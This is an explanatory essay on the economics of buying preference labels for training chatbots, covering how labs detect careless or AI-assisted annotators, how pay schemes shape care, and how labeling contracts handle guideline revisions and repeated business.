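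The added sentences may also have made the survey-style check worse than it needed to be. The researchers assigned the required response at random. In one example, the added sentence told annotators to select an answer recommending hurtful posts about a former partner, although the task was to choose the safer response. An annotator who judged that pair carefully but missed the added sentence would have failed the check.

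Every annotator could earn the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder. It does provide evidence about how to tell annotators apart, which is useful for deciding whom to keep.

### Experts or repeated items

A companion paper by much the same group asks how many labels a lab must inspect to judge one annotator. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe an annotator who judges a share η of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. If an expert then labels the same pairs, the two agree with probability:

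P(agree with expert) = (1 + c × η) / 2

The number c measures how clear the pairs are. For a single pair, it is four times the product of how far a careful annotator's chance of choosing A is from one half and how far the expert's is. If both would choose A 95 percent of the time, c is 0.81, and a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert about 90 percent of the time. If both would choose A only 60 percent of the time, c is 0.04, and they agree 52 percent of the time. An annotator who tosses a coin agrees with the expert 50 percent of the time in either case, so an audit of close pairs can hardly distinguish the best annotator from the worst.

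Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully careful annotator from one who puts little effort into some of the work. For three of four preference datasets, even the best possible test needed between 100 and 500 labels per annotator. The fourth, from Skywork, had mostly clear pairs and needed far fewer. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly audit would cover a large part of the work. At $10 per expert judgment, auditing 300 labels would cost $3,000, three times what the lab paid for all 1,000. Liu and colleagues point out that a lab with that budget could have the experts do the labeling instead.

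They suggest giving annotators some pairs twice instead. An annotator's two labels on the same pair match with probability:

P(same label twice) = (1 + (1 − δ) × η) / 2

Here δ allows for careful people who change their minds. The formula doesn't depend on whether other people would agree with the annotator, so close pairs don't weaken the test. If δ is 2 percent, a fully careful annotator matches 99 percent of the time, and one who tosses a coin on a fifth of the pairs matches about 89 percent of the time. Repeats therefore beat experts whenever 1 − δ exceeds the average c, and in the researchers' calculations repeats usually did beat experts.

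The argument depends on δ being small. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people made the same choice again only 68 percent of the time. If those people were fully careful, δ was 0.64. An expert audit would then be at least as informative as asking the same person again on pairs where annotators and expert each lean 80 to 20 toward the same answer. The test was too small to settle the matter. However, people were less consistent on close choices, whereas *How Humans Help LLMs* treats δ as the same for every pair.

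The assumption that careless annotators answer at random matters even more. A careless annotator who always picks the longer answer will pass every repeat test, and so will someone who misreads the guideline and applies the mistake consistently. An audit could catch both, provided the expert knows what the lab wants. A lab might sensibly use repeated items to screen everyone at low cost, then have the expert audit only the annotators who pass. The expert should look for patterns in the pairs where they disagree, since the agreement rate alone won't show whether someone is careless or has misunderstood a rule.

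### What pay does to the part nobody measures

Rasmusen's salesman, who stops helping colleagues once his pay depends on sales, illustrates a general result that paying for only the measurable part of a job can lead workers to neglect the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) begin *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity and writing skills and teach whatever is on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

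A labeling job with two parts, finishing comparisons and reading them carefully, might pay:

pay = fixed wage + a × comparisons finished + b × measured care

If nobody can measure care, b has to be zero. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, both parts of the job draw on the same attention, so an annotator can shift attention from care to speed without any extra effort and earn a for each extra comparison. Any reward for speed then reduces care. If a is also zero, the annotator has no financial reason to favor either, and a fixed wage can be the best contract, provided people will do a reasonable amount of work without incentive pay. More generally, the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentives should be for other parts that draw on the same attention.

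Suppose a vendor pays $1 per comparison. An annotator who spends two minutes checking length, layout and obvious errors finishes 30 comparisons an hour and earns $30. One who reads both answers and looks up the ibuprofen dose takes six minutes, finishes ten and earns $10. Careful reading costs $20 an hour in lost pay. For an annotator who cares only about money, it is worthwhile only if:

hourly chance of detection × loss from dismissal > $20

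If dismissal would cost the annotator $1,000, mostly in lost future work, the chance of detection has to be above 2 percent an hour. If the annotator could find similar work within days and would lose only $200, the chance has to be above 10 percent. Annotators who take pride in their work may read carefully anyway, but they will earn a third as much as colleagues who don't read carefully, and some of them will leave.

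Annotators can appear diligent while making only quick, superficial checks. In an early OpenAI project on summaries, annotators checked mainly for copying, which is much faster than checking whether a summary is accurate.

Hourly pay removes the $20 penalty. At $20 an hour, the annotator earns the same for ten careful comparisons as for 30 quick ones. But some annotators might then do only five, so the vendor sets a target for the average time per task. Most workers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey had such a target. If the target is three minutes and missing it can get them fired, annotators again have a reason not to spend six minutes on a comparison. A vendor that charges the lab by the label and pays annotators by the hour also loses money on every slow reader.

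A bonus for answering golden questions correctly rewards care that can be measured, so b no longer has to be zero. If annotators can't pick out the golden questions, they have to read every pair at least closely enough to answer the clear ones correctly. But an experienced annotator may notice that golden questions always have clear answers. When two answers are hard to compare, the annotator can then be fairly sure that the pair isn't a test and that a quick guess won't affect the bonus. In that case the bonus encourages care only on the easy pairs. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested on annotators.

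Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak incentives. In labeling, one annotator could check whether the stated dose is right and earn a fee for each correct check. A second annotator, on a fixed wage, could receive the result and decide which answer is better overall. Using two annotators would cost more per pair of answers, so a lab might reserve this arrangement for medicine and other subjects where errors matter most.

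Restrictions can also replace incentives. The theory predicts tighter limits on outside activities in jobs where performance is hard to measure. Vendors would struggle to enforce such limits on freelancers who work at home and may have a second project or a chatbot open in another window.

### Paying for agreement

If the lab has no known answer for a pair, it can score an annotator by how well their label agrees with other annotators' labels. This is tempting for preference labels because the lab may already be paying several annotators to label the same pair, and the method seems to apply to unclear cases as well as clear ones.

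Suppose an annotator thinks a short, accurate answer about ibuprofen is better than a longer one, but expects 70 percent of colleagues to choose the longer one. With a 50-cent bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague, choosing the long answer earns an average of 35 cents, compared with 15 cents for the short one. The annotator who understands the guideline best may therefore earn the most by ignoring it and guessing what others will choose. If all the annotators reason this way, their labels will reflect what they think a typical annotator prefers. Agreement will be high, and the lab may take this as a sign that its guideline works.

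Economists have designed subtler payments that reward honest opinions when nobody can observe the truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses two older methods, output agreement and the Bayesian truth serum. Under the truth serum, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they are rewarded for answers that prove more common than people predicted. If annotators expect 30 percent to choose the short answer and 40 percent do, those who chose it gain. People who honestly give a minority answer can therefore earn more than those who give a majority answer that is no more common than predicted.

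A related method, correlated agreement, doesn't require predictions. It gives an annotator a point for agreeing with a colleague on the same question and takes one away if their answers to two different questions agree, as Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. Someone who always chooses the second answer gains and loses points equally often and ends up near zero. Annotators score well only if their labels vary from pair to pair in the same way as other people's.

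Annotators can still earn the reward by using a shortcut whose result varies from pair to pair. If most of them choose the longer answer, they will agree more often on the same pair than on different ones. The method also can't distinguish a correct reading of the guideline from a popular misreading, such as one a vendor's manager taught the whole team.

### When a chatbot does the labeling

AI models are now the most convenient shortcut for contractors. Cox obtained internal documents from OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors, and spoke to three people who work on them. One said that colleagues lost their jobs for using AI "all the time". Two of the three worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. One contractor, who admitted using AI and said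 there had been no joy in the job, shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of the work.

Reviewers on these projects look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion times. One document bans AI detectors as unreliable and tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern, without telling suspects what gave them away. This secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also leaves honest annotators who lose a job by mistake with little way to contest the decision.

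Researchers report similar problems. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. The rate was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, who may have had more chances to see such answers or be better at spotting them. The paper also cites a study in which 34 percent of Prolific participants said they used AI for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

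An older case suggests that workers caught submitting bad work didn't always face serious consequences. Futurism, summarizing documents that the magazine *Inc.* obtained, reports that a Scale AI program to train Google's models received large amounts of "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said many of the people responsible still got paid, and some who were caught came back by disguising their location.

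None of these figures measures how many preference labels come from AI. The survey concerns written text, where style can reveal AI use. A label is a single choice and has no style, and many of the usual precautions, such as disabling copy and paste, were designed for text. If a lab also asks for a written reason, reviewers at least have some text to examine. When there is only a label, a very fast response can still suggest AI use, but an annotator can easily wait before clicking.

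If pasting a pair into a chatbot takes 30 seconds, an annotator paid $1 a comparison could earn $120 an hour that way, against $10 for careful reading. A 2 percent hourly risk of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $20 an hour, far less than the $110 difference. An annotator who slows down to avoid suspicion earns less but can spend the spare time on something else.

Ordinary checks don't help much either. A reward model can select good golden questions because it predicts their answers with near certainty, but a strong chatbot will probably get the same questions right. If the chatbot is 98 percent accurate on them, it passes the 20-question test more than 99.9 percent of the time. Annotators who use the same chatbot will also agree with each other, so paying for agreement rewards them.

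Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose a way to repair agreement scoring. The lab has a popular AI model label the same pairs, then compares annotators only across pairs that the model labeled the same way. Among the pairs where the model chose A, an annotator who copies it always chooses A. That annotator agrees with a colleague as often on two different pairs as on the same pair, and so scores about zero. Annotators who sometimes notice a wrong dose that the model missed will agree with each other on those pairs, and so score above zero.

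The researchers checked their assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels with five types of AI model. After they accounted for the lab's own AI labels, people's labels were still more closely related to each other than AI labels were, as long as the annotators and the lab used the same model. The method then identified simulated cheats more robustly than the alternatives. It works less well if the lab guesses the wrong model. It may also miss people who form their own view and then mix it with the AI's answer, and catching them could require many labels with known answers.

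### Why better AI makes careful labels more expensive

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study annotators who have an AI assistant built into the labeling software. The assistant is wrong with probability p. An annotator who makes effort e catches its mistakes with probability q(e), so the accuracy of the final label is:

1 − p × (1 − q(e))

If the assistant is wrong 20 percent of the time, an annotator who accepts all its labels is 80 percent accurate and a perfectly careful one is 100 percent accurate. If the assistant is wrong 2 percent of the time, the annotator who accepts all its labels is 98 percent accurate. Careful reading then improves only one label in 50, so paying for accuracy rewards careful reading only that often.

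Suppose reading a pair carefully takes effort that the annotator values at 50 cents. If the error rate is 20 percent, reading changes the outcome a fifth of the time, so the lab must pay at least $2.50 per correct label to make reading worthwhile. If the error rate is 2 percent, the minimum is $25. Yin and colleagues proved that when pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p as the error rate p falls. More elaborate formulas can slow this growth but can't stop it. The result covers bonuses based on ordinary golden questions and on agreement with other annotators.

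Their solution is to plant mistakes. In a small share of pairs, which they call sentinels, the lab makes the assistant give a wrong answer and pays a bonus to anyone who corrects it. If 5 percent of pairs are sentinels, a $10 bonus makes reading each pair worth 50 cents on average, however accurate the assistant normally is. The lab can also reuse real mistakes that annotators have already corrected, which look more natural but are limited in number.

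This works only if annotators can't recognize the planted mistakes and the lab controls the assistant. If an annotator secretly consults a chatbot the lab doesn't control, the lab would instead have to collect pairs that common chatbots get wrong. Yin and colleagues warn that this may make the set of tasks unrepresentative. Such pairs will presumably get harder to find as chatbots improve.

A sentinel also needs a right answer that the lab already knows. A planted error in the maximum dose of ibuprofen would work, since anyone can look up the correct dose. The original ibuprofen pair can't be a sentinel until the lab decides which answer it prefers.

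## Revising the guideline while the work is under way

A lab often doesn't decide how it wants annotators to judge pairs like the ibuprofen one until they have already labeled some of them. By then the lab has a contract, a delivery schedule and labels made under the old rule.

### Six weeks of deliveries

Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a six-week, $500,000 contract with weekly batches. The lab and vendor use the early batches for calibration, bringing annotators' judgments into line with what the lab wants. The lab expects to discard a larger share of these batches than of later ones for poor quality. By week four or five, it hopes the labels are visibly improving its model.

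Lambert doesn't spell out each step of the cycle, but it probably goes roughly like this. The vendor delivers the first batch. Researchers at the lab read a sample, especially pairs on which annotators disagreed, and separate careless labels from those that follow an unintended reading of the guideline. They settle the disputed cases and add their decisions to the guideline as rules or examples. The vendor briefs its annotators on the new version, and the next batch shows whether they understood it. Somebody also has to update the golden questions, or annotators who follow the new rules will fail tests that still have the old answers.

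A change to the guideline takes time to reach annotators. Suppose the contract covers 50,000 labels, with 5,000 in each of the first two weeks and 10,000 in each of the other four. If the lab needs a week to review a batch and the vendor needs a few days to brief annotators, a decision prompted by the first batch won't reach them until partway through the third week. By then they will have labeled the whole second batch under a rule the lab wants to replace. Keeping the early batches small reduces the number of labels wasted this way.

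The lab also has to be ready to use the labels. Lambert warns that data a team can't feed straight into training often goes stale. A team new to this work may see no clear improvement by the last weeks and still have to keep collecting labels for answers from a model it doesn't trust.

Repeated collection goes back to at least 2023, when Meta released Llama 2. Lambert cites the 14 stages of data collection for that model. A year later, Mu and colleagues described OpenAI's setting as a lab periodically retraining its chatbot to fit an updated specification of how it should behave.

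### Why labs expect to change the rules

Labs plan for revision partly because they find out what they want by looking at labels. A researcher may have no opinion on how much a missing kidney warning matters until two annotators choose different answers for sensible reasons.

The answers also change. Annotators usually judge answers from the current model, so each round of training gives them kinds of answers that nobody had seen when the lab wrote the guideline. An early model might often get doses wrong, and the guideline would concentrate on dosing errors. A later one might get the doses right but attach five warnings to every answer, and the lab would need a rule about excessive warnings. Mu and colleagues note that safety data can become outdated as guidelines change in response to better models or new behavior by users.

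A label can therefore go out of date because the model has changed and no longer gives that kind of answer, which leaves the label correct but not much use. If the guideline has changed, the label may still cover a relevant kind of answer but train the model on the old rule.

### Promising a process instead of a product

Companies in other industries also buy things that nobody can describe in advance. *Contracting for Innovation* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott, 2009) examines three contracts in which companies committed to working out the product together.

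In 2001, the farm machinery maker Deere signed a five-year agreement with Stanadyne, which makes engine parts. Deere didn't have to buy anything unless it placed an order, and new products would replace many of the listed parts before the agreement ended. Deere evaluated its suppliers twice a year on quality, delivery, technical support, cost management and "wavelength", which covered attitude, responsiveness and communication. It could act on its own teams' observations without having to prove them in court.

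Apple sold a factory to the manufacturer SCI in 1996 and promised to buy a share of its computers from SCI for three years. The two companies would develop the specifications together. If Apple wanted to change a design, SCI had a week to report the cost and other effects, and Apple then decided whether to go ahead. In another contract, the drug company Warner-Lambert and the smaller firm Ligand set up a research committee with three members from each side. Its decisions had to be unanimous, and disputes went to a senior executive from each company.

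Gilson and colleagues argue that such arrangements discourage exploitation because each side invests in learning about the other's abilities and character, and would have to start again with a new partner. Dispute procedures also help the parties tell whether a disagreement is honest. Managers have reason to settle disputes themselves because their superiors won't want to step in.

As with these contracts, the parties to a labeling contract can agree on a schedule of reviews long before they can agree on what a good label is. Apple's procedure for changes would be easy to copy, but waiting a week for a cost estimate would take up a sixth of the time in Lambert's contract, so a day or two would be more suitable.

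The fit is poorer in other respects. Switching costs have little time to build up in six weeks, and much of what the vendor learns about the lab's wishes is held by annotators who may leave. SCI helped design the computers, whereas a vendor may only receive an amended guideline, even though its annotators often know best which clauses are unclear. Gilson and colleagues also caution that they used three contracts to develop a theory, not to prove it, and don't know how far it generalizes.

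### Fixed price or cost-plus

Amending a guideline costs money, and who pays depends on the contract. If a vendor has 500 annotators and each needs ten minutes to study a new rule, at $30 an hour, briefing them costs $2,500 before any relabeling.

Under a fixed-price contract, the lab might pay $10 for each accepted label, however long it takes. Under a cost-plus contract, it would reimburse the vendor's costs and add a fee. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, modeled this choice based on the construction industry. A fixed price gives the seller a reason to keep costs down, but any change to the plans requires renegotiation. Cost-plus makes changes easy but weakens the incentive to save.

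Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, put the model in a simpler form. For a given set of plans, it implies that a buyer should choose cost-plus if:

chance that the plans need changing × value lost in renegotiation > extra cost from weaker incentives

Suppose haggling over an amended guideline would cost the lab $80,000 in delay and lost cooperation, while a cost-plus contract would add $50,000 to the bill. Cost-plus is then better if the chance of an amendment is above 62.5 percent. Labs almost always amend their guidelines, so cost-plus seems better under this model.

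Evidence from construction partly supports the model. Bajari and colleagues studied private building projects in Northern California between 1995 and 2000. Owners were more likely to negotiate a contract, rather than invite competing bids, when the project was complex, and negotiated contracts are usually cost-plus. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimated in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* that the costs of adapting highway paving contracts average about 10 percent of the winning bid. The same share of a $500,000 labeling contract would be $50,000, but paving is a very different business, and there is no comparable estimate for labeling.

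Cost-plus contracts are harder to monitor in labeling than in construction. A building's owner can inspect the walls, but a lab that pays for six minutes of reading can't easily tell whether the annotator spent them reading. Software such as OpenAI's Feather, in which contractors do their work, could help a lab check the hours worked, but not how attentively the annotator read.

American building contracts offer a compromise. Chakravarty and MacLeod (2006), in *Construction Contracts*, studied the standard forms of the American Institute of Architects. Under the fixed-price form, the buyer can order minor changes at no extra charge. The contractor must also carry out any major changes the buyer orders, but can charge for the additional costs if it documents them.

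They illustrate this with a homeowner who hires a painter for $5,000 to paint a house pink. After the painter has bought $1,000 of paint, the owner learns that local rules allow only light gray and that the fine for a pink house is $10,000. If the painter could insist on pink, the owner would have to pay heavily for permission to switch. Under the standard contract, the owner pays another $1,000 for gray paint, and the painter still makes the expected $1,000 profit.

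A labeling contract could work the same way. Clarifications that take annotators only a few minutes would be free to the lab, which would pay documented costs for anything larger. The parties would have to agree on the threshold, and on whether ten small clarifications in a week still count as small. They would also have to consider the annotators, because a vendor that pays only for accepted labels can avoid the $2,500 briefing cost by having each of the 500 annotators study the new rule for ten unpaid minutes.

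### When the lab can't wait

Hold-up, in economics, is when one party uses the other's dependence to extract better terms after the other has committed itself. A deadline alone can create this dependence. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, give the example of a wedding caterer. Six months before the wedding, the family can choose among many caterers, and the caterer among many weddings. A week before, each would have trouble replacing the other.

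By week four of a labeling contract, the lab may have reserved computers for a training run, and other vendors may have no annotators free for weeks. Suppose a delay would cost the lab $200,000, and applying a change to the guideline would cost the vendor $20,000. The vendor could demand $150,000 for the change, and the lab would still be better off paying than waiting. A contractual right to order changes at documented cost should limit the price to $20,000, but a vendor that works slowly can still cause costly delays before a court hears the case.

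The vendor faces a risk too. It has trained its annotators on this lab's guideline, and the lab could refuse to pay for a batch because the labels break a rule it wrote after they had finished. The contract could prevent this by requiring the lab to judge each batch by the version of the guideline in force when the annotators labeled it.

It isn't clear how often vendors overcharge for changes to a guideline. Lambert describes vendors that delivered only under threat, but they had broken existing promises, not overcharged for a change. Economists see hold-up as a reason for a buyer to own its supplier, but a lab with a six-week contract can do little to change who owns the vendor before the next batch.

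### The letter and the spirit of the contract

Even if neither side tries to exploit the other, they may disagree about what is fair. Hart and Moore distinguish performance within the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, from performance within its spirit, which it can't. In their theory, people willingly perform within the spirit if they feel they are getting what they are entitled to, but hold some of that performance back if they feel short-changed. Hart and Moore call this withholding "shading."

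The contract is the reference point for these feelings. If it allows only one outcome, each side expects that outcome and nobody is aggrieved. If it allows several, each side feels entitled to the one that suits it best. The model measures a party's grievance as the gap between that outcome and what the party actually gets, and the harm that follows is:

loss to the other party = θ × grievance

Here θ is a number above 0 and at most 1 that reflects how willing and able people are to retaliate.

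Suppose a labeling contract allows any payment from nothing to $40,000 for a major amendment, and the lab and vendor settle on $20,000. The lab thinks it should have paid nothing and the vendor thinks it should have received $40,000, so each has a grievance of $20,000. If θ is 0.5, each costs the other $10,000 through shading. If the contract had fixed the payment at $20,000 from the start, both losses would have been zero.

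A vendor that shades, or does only what the contract requires, can still deliver 10,000 labels on time and pass its golden questions. But its reviewers might stop reporting unclear clauses, and its managers might stop assigning their best people to the project. The lab might shade too, by answering questions slowly or refusing a reasonable extension.

Under the theory, the parties should fix whatever they would fight over most, usually the price, and leave the rest open. Hart and Moore use it to explain ordinary employment, in which the wage is fixed in advance and the employer chooses the tasks. For labeling, this might mean agreeing on an hourly rate for briefing and relabeling and letting the lab choose the rules. This fits well with the building contracts, in which the buyer decides on changes and pays for them on terms set in advance.

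Hart and Moore acknowledged that their behavioral assumptions were strong and that no single experiment supported them exactly. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder tested the theory with trading experiments in a follow-up, also called *Contracts as Reference Points*. They found a significant amount of shading under flexible contracts and much less under rigid ones.

Two things make the theory harder to apply to labeling. First, it assumes that the parties accept their original terms as fair because they agreed on them in a reasonably competitive market. In the seller's market that Lambert describes, a lab may feel overcharged from the start. Second, the people best placed to shade are the annotators, who haven't signed the lab's contract. If the lab pays $20,000 for an amendment and the vendor keeps it all, the annotators may have a grievance even though the vendor has none.

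### Writing loyalty and equity into the contract

A contract can't list a price for every possible surprise. Frydlinger and Hart (2023), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, suggest adding principles for deciding what is reasonable when something unexpected happens. They focus on loyalty, which means treating the other side's interests as comparable in importance to one's own, and equity, which means seeking proportionate outcomes. They argue that most people already care about such norms to some extent, and that putting them in a formal contract, along with regular ways of communicating, will make people care more.

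In their model, something goes wrong and the buyer decides how far to help the seller. If both sides are purely selfish, the buyer offers no help and the seller feels entitled to full help. Each side's view becomes more moderate as it gives more weight to the other's interests. Suppose full help would cost a lab $20,000 and save its vendor the same amount, and each side gives the other's interests 40 percent of the weight and its own 60 percent. With one plausible setting for the model's remaining parameter, the lab will offer about 31 percent of full help and the vendor will expect about 69 percent. The disagreement falls from $20,000 to about $7,700, and shading falls in proportion.

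In a shorter account of the same research, Hart and Frydlinger (2023) describe a dispute between the health authority on Vancouver Island in Canada and a group of hospital doctors. The doctors' workload rose sharply, and the authority didn't respond to their repeated requests for more hours. Some doctors refused to admit patients from the emergency room, and in 2015 the administration temporarily suspended several doctors' privileges. The two sides decided in 2016 to try a contract based on guiding principles, signed one in 2018 and have since reported a much better relationship.

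This is encouraging but weak evidence. The two sides might have got on better anyway after such a bad period, and Frydlinger helped develop the method and advises organizations on using it. Hart and Frydlinger say much more work is needed to find out how general their ideas are.

An earlier version of the paper, by Frydlinger and Hart (2019), accounts for the time people must spend discussing such principles before the principles mean anything to them. In that version, the effort is worthwhile only if surprises are fairly likely. Surprises are common in labeling, but a six-week contract leaves little time to benefit from that effort, so the approach would make more sense for a vendor the lab expects to use for years.

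### One amendment, worked through

In the invented contract for 50,000 labels, the vendor has delivered 20,000 by the end of week three, when the lab adds two rules about medicines. The first is that an answer with a wrong dose always loses. The second is that if neither answer has a wrong dose, an answer that leaves out a serious warning loses to one that includes it. Answer A now wins the ibuprofen pair because it has the right dose.

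Suppose 1,000 of the delivered pairs concern medicines, and in 400 of those both answers give the right dose but only one has the warning. The sums below leave out pairs like the ibuprofen one, which are rarer. Annotators had chosen the answer with the warning in 280 of the 400. The other 120 labels are wrong under the revised guideline, though they were acceptable when the annotators made them.

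Only 120 of the 20,000 labels, or 0.6 percent, are wrong, but the lab doesn't know which ones. Relabeling all 20,000 pairs at $10 each would cost $200,000. Searching for the names of medicines could narrow this to 1,000 pairs and $10,000. The new rule applies to 400 of those pairs, so if annotators apply it correctly 95 percent of the time, about 20 labels will still be wrong. The lab will have corrected the other 100 at $100 each. If it could pick out just the 400 relevant pairs, each correction would cost $40. The cost of relabeling therefore depends a great deal on how well the lab can search its old data.

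Leaving the old labels alone also weakens the preference for warnings that the reward model learns. The remaining 30,000 labels should include another 600 pairs of this kind, and annotators will choose the answer with the warning in about 570. Adding the old 280 gives 850 out of 1,000, or 85 percent. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model would learn to score a warning about 1.7 points higher. If the lab relabeled or deleted the old pairs, the figure would be 95 percent and the difference about 2.9 points. Deleting them costs little and leaves no gap here, because the new labels cover the same kind of case. But if the lab can search only by medicine, it will also delete 600 labels that were still good, for which it paid $6,000.

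The lab could also keep the old rule until the contract ends. The new rule cuts the error rate from 30 to 5 percent in pairs that make up 2 percent of the work, so it prevents five errors per 1,000 future labels. The next table compares the savings with the $2,500 cost of briefing, using the earlier figure of $20 per error and ignoring any delay.

| Amendment takes effect after | Labels still to come | Errors prevented | Saving | Worth $2,500? |
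|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 45,000 | 225 | $4,500 | Yes |
| Week 3 | 30,000 | 150 | $3,000 | Yes |
| Week 4 | 20,000 | 100 | $2,000 | No |
| Week 5 | 10,000 | 50 | $1,000 | No |

On these figures, the lab should change the rule only if at least 25,000 labels remain, and it should never pay to relabel. At $200 per error, which may be more realistic for missing safety warnings, changing the rule would be worthwhile with as few as 2,500 labels left, and relabeling would save more than it costs even with the crude search. If the lab expects to change the same rule again next week, though, it may do better to wait and brief everyone once.

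Good records make it easier to revise a guideline. If every label includes the guideline version the annotator used, the lab can at least find the labels made under the old one. Recording separate judgments helps even more. In Mu and colleagues' simplified instruction for rating refusals, a short apology with a statement that the model can't help scores 7, and each fault, such as judgmental language, takes off a point. If the lab later decides that judgmental language should take off three points, it can recalculate the scores in minutes if annotators recorded each fault separately, but someone will have to reread the answers if they recorded only the total.

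## How the prospect of future business supports faithful labeling

A court could make a labeling vendor do little more than deliver on time and pass its golden questions. If the vendor also pays for the extra minutes its annotators spend looking up the maximum dose of ibuprofen before they choose, the most likely reason is that it wants the lab's next contract. Economists have worked out how much effort the prospect of future business can support when that effort can't be proven in court. Their theory is about employers and suppliers in general, so applying it to labeling is an inference, and the figures here for labs, vendors and annotators are invented.

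### A bonus the lab doesn't have to pay

Suppose a lab's researchers read a sample of each batch and can tell faithful work from work that only passes the tests, but couldn't prove the difference to a judge. The lab therefore promises a discretionary bonus instead of one tied to golden questions. This arrangement requires the vendor to trust the lab to pay and the lab to trust the vendor to do the work.

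*Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) models promises of this kind. A simplified version of the model uses four quantities. The vendor's extra cost of doing one batch faithfully is c, and the bonus is b. The joint gain, S, is how much better off the lab and the vendor are in total with a faithful batch than with their best alternatives, after subtracting c. The weight they put on the next batch is δ, a number between 0 and 1. With weekly batches, interest hardly matters, so δ is roughly the chance that there will be a next batch.

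If either side breaks its promise, the other stops trusting it and they lose all the later gains. The next batch is worth δS today, the one after that δ²S, and so on:

δS + δ²S + δ³S + … = δ/(1 − δ) × S

Call the vendor's part of this sum V and the lab's part L. A vendor that skimps saves c but loses the bonus and V, so it works faithfully if:

c ≤ b + V

A lab that refuses to pay keeps b but loses L, so it pays if:

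b ≤ L

Both can be true only if the cost of faithful work is no more than everything the two sides stand to lose:

c ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × S

Let c be $40,000 and S be $10,000. If δ is 0.9, future business is worth nine times S, or $90,000, which exceeds c, so the arrangement holds. It fails if δ is 0.75, because future business is then worth three times S, or $30,000. The dividing line is a δ of 0.8, where future business is worth exactly c.

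The split of the gain affects only the size of the bonus. If the lab gets $8,000 of each $10,000 and δ is 0.9, V is $18,000 and L is $72,000. Any bonus from $22,000 to $72,000 will work, and the base price can adjust to keep the split the same. If δ is 0.75, the vendor would need a bonus of at least $34,000, but the lab would lose only $24,000 by not paying it, so it wouldn't pay.

Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, showed that the best relational contracts often keep the same terms from one period to the next, and that when effort is hidden they need only two levels of pay. For a labeling contract, that could mean offering the same bonus on every batch and paying either all of it or none. Levin also found that the parties can promise only a limited amount of pay because the contract must enforce itself. In the example, a vendor wouldn't believe a lab that promised $100,000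 for an excellent batch, because the lab would lose only $72,000 by breaking its word.

### Better alternatives and bigger temptations

Baker and colleagues measure the gain from continuing a relationship against the best fallback available after a broken promise. A better fallback reduces that gain, so it can end a relationship that was still worth having.

| Invented situation | S per batch | δ | Most that c can be | Does $40,000 of faithful work hold? |
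|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady relationship | $10,000 | 0.9 | $90,000 | Yes |
| Next batch less likely | $10,000 | 0.75 | $30,000 | No |
| Lab's fallback improves by $4,000 a batch | $6,000 | 0.9 | $54,000 | Yes |
| Lab's fallback improves by $6,000 a batch | $4,000 | 0.9 | $36,000 | No |

In the last row, the lab and vendor together would still gain $4,000 a batch by continuing, but that is no longer enough to keep them both honest, so they end up with the fallback. A lab that finds a cheap second vendor might therefore see the first one's work get worse, even though the first vendor's staff are as capable as before.

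A study of firms in Vietnam in the mid-1990s, cited in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012), fits this part of the theory. It found that suppliers gave customers longer to pay when there were fewer similar suppliers nearby. A customer with fewer other places to buy has more to lose by not paying.

Often the vendor doesn't know how good the lab's alternatives are. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) analyzes a buyer that keeps this private. In that analysis, a buyer with the bargaining power wants to make its alternatives look worse than they are, so that the seller will believe its promise of payment. It then wants to break that promise. If the seller has the bargaining power, the buyer wants to make its alternatives look better, so that it can keep more of the gain. In a seller's market like the one Lambert describes,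 a lab would have reason to exaggerate how good its alternatives are. That might get it a lower price, but a vendor that believes it will also expect less future business.

The cost of keeping a promise can also jump. If a rival lab offers double pay for medical annotators one week, faithful work on that week's batch might cost the vendor $100,000, more than the $90,000 the relationship is worth. Gibbons and Henderson describe a more flexible arrangement, in which the parties cooperate fully in ordinary periods and only partly when the temptation is high. The lab could ask the vendor to read only the medical pairs carefully that week, then return to the usual standard. Otherwise the relationship breaks down, as happened in the oil industry, where governments nationalized foreign-owned assets 98 times between 1960 and 2006. Nationalizations were more likely when oil prices were high and political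 institutions were weak.

### When everyone knows which batch is the last

In the last week of the six-week contract in Lambert's account, the vendor can save $40,000 by skimping on the final batch and the lab can withhold the bonus, and neither has any later gains to lose. Both can see this coming in week five, so good behavior that week can't be rewarded with good behavior in week six. The same reasoning applies to each earlier week, so in the model, a contract with a known end and nothing after it supports no faithful work.

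Real managers probably don't reason this relentlessly, but a laboratory experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, cited by Gibbons and Henderson, supports the general prediction. People cooperated more when their game was more likely to continue.

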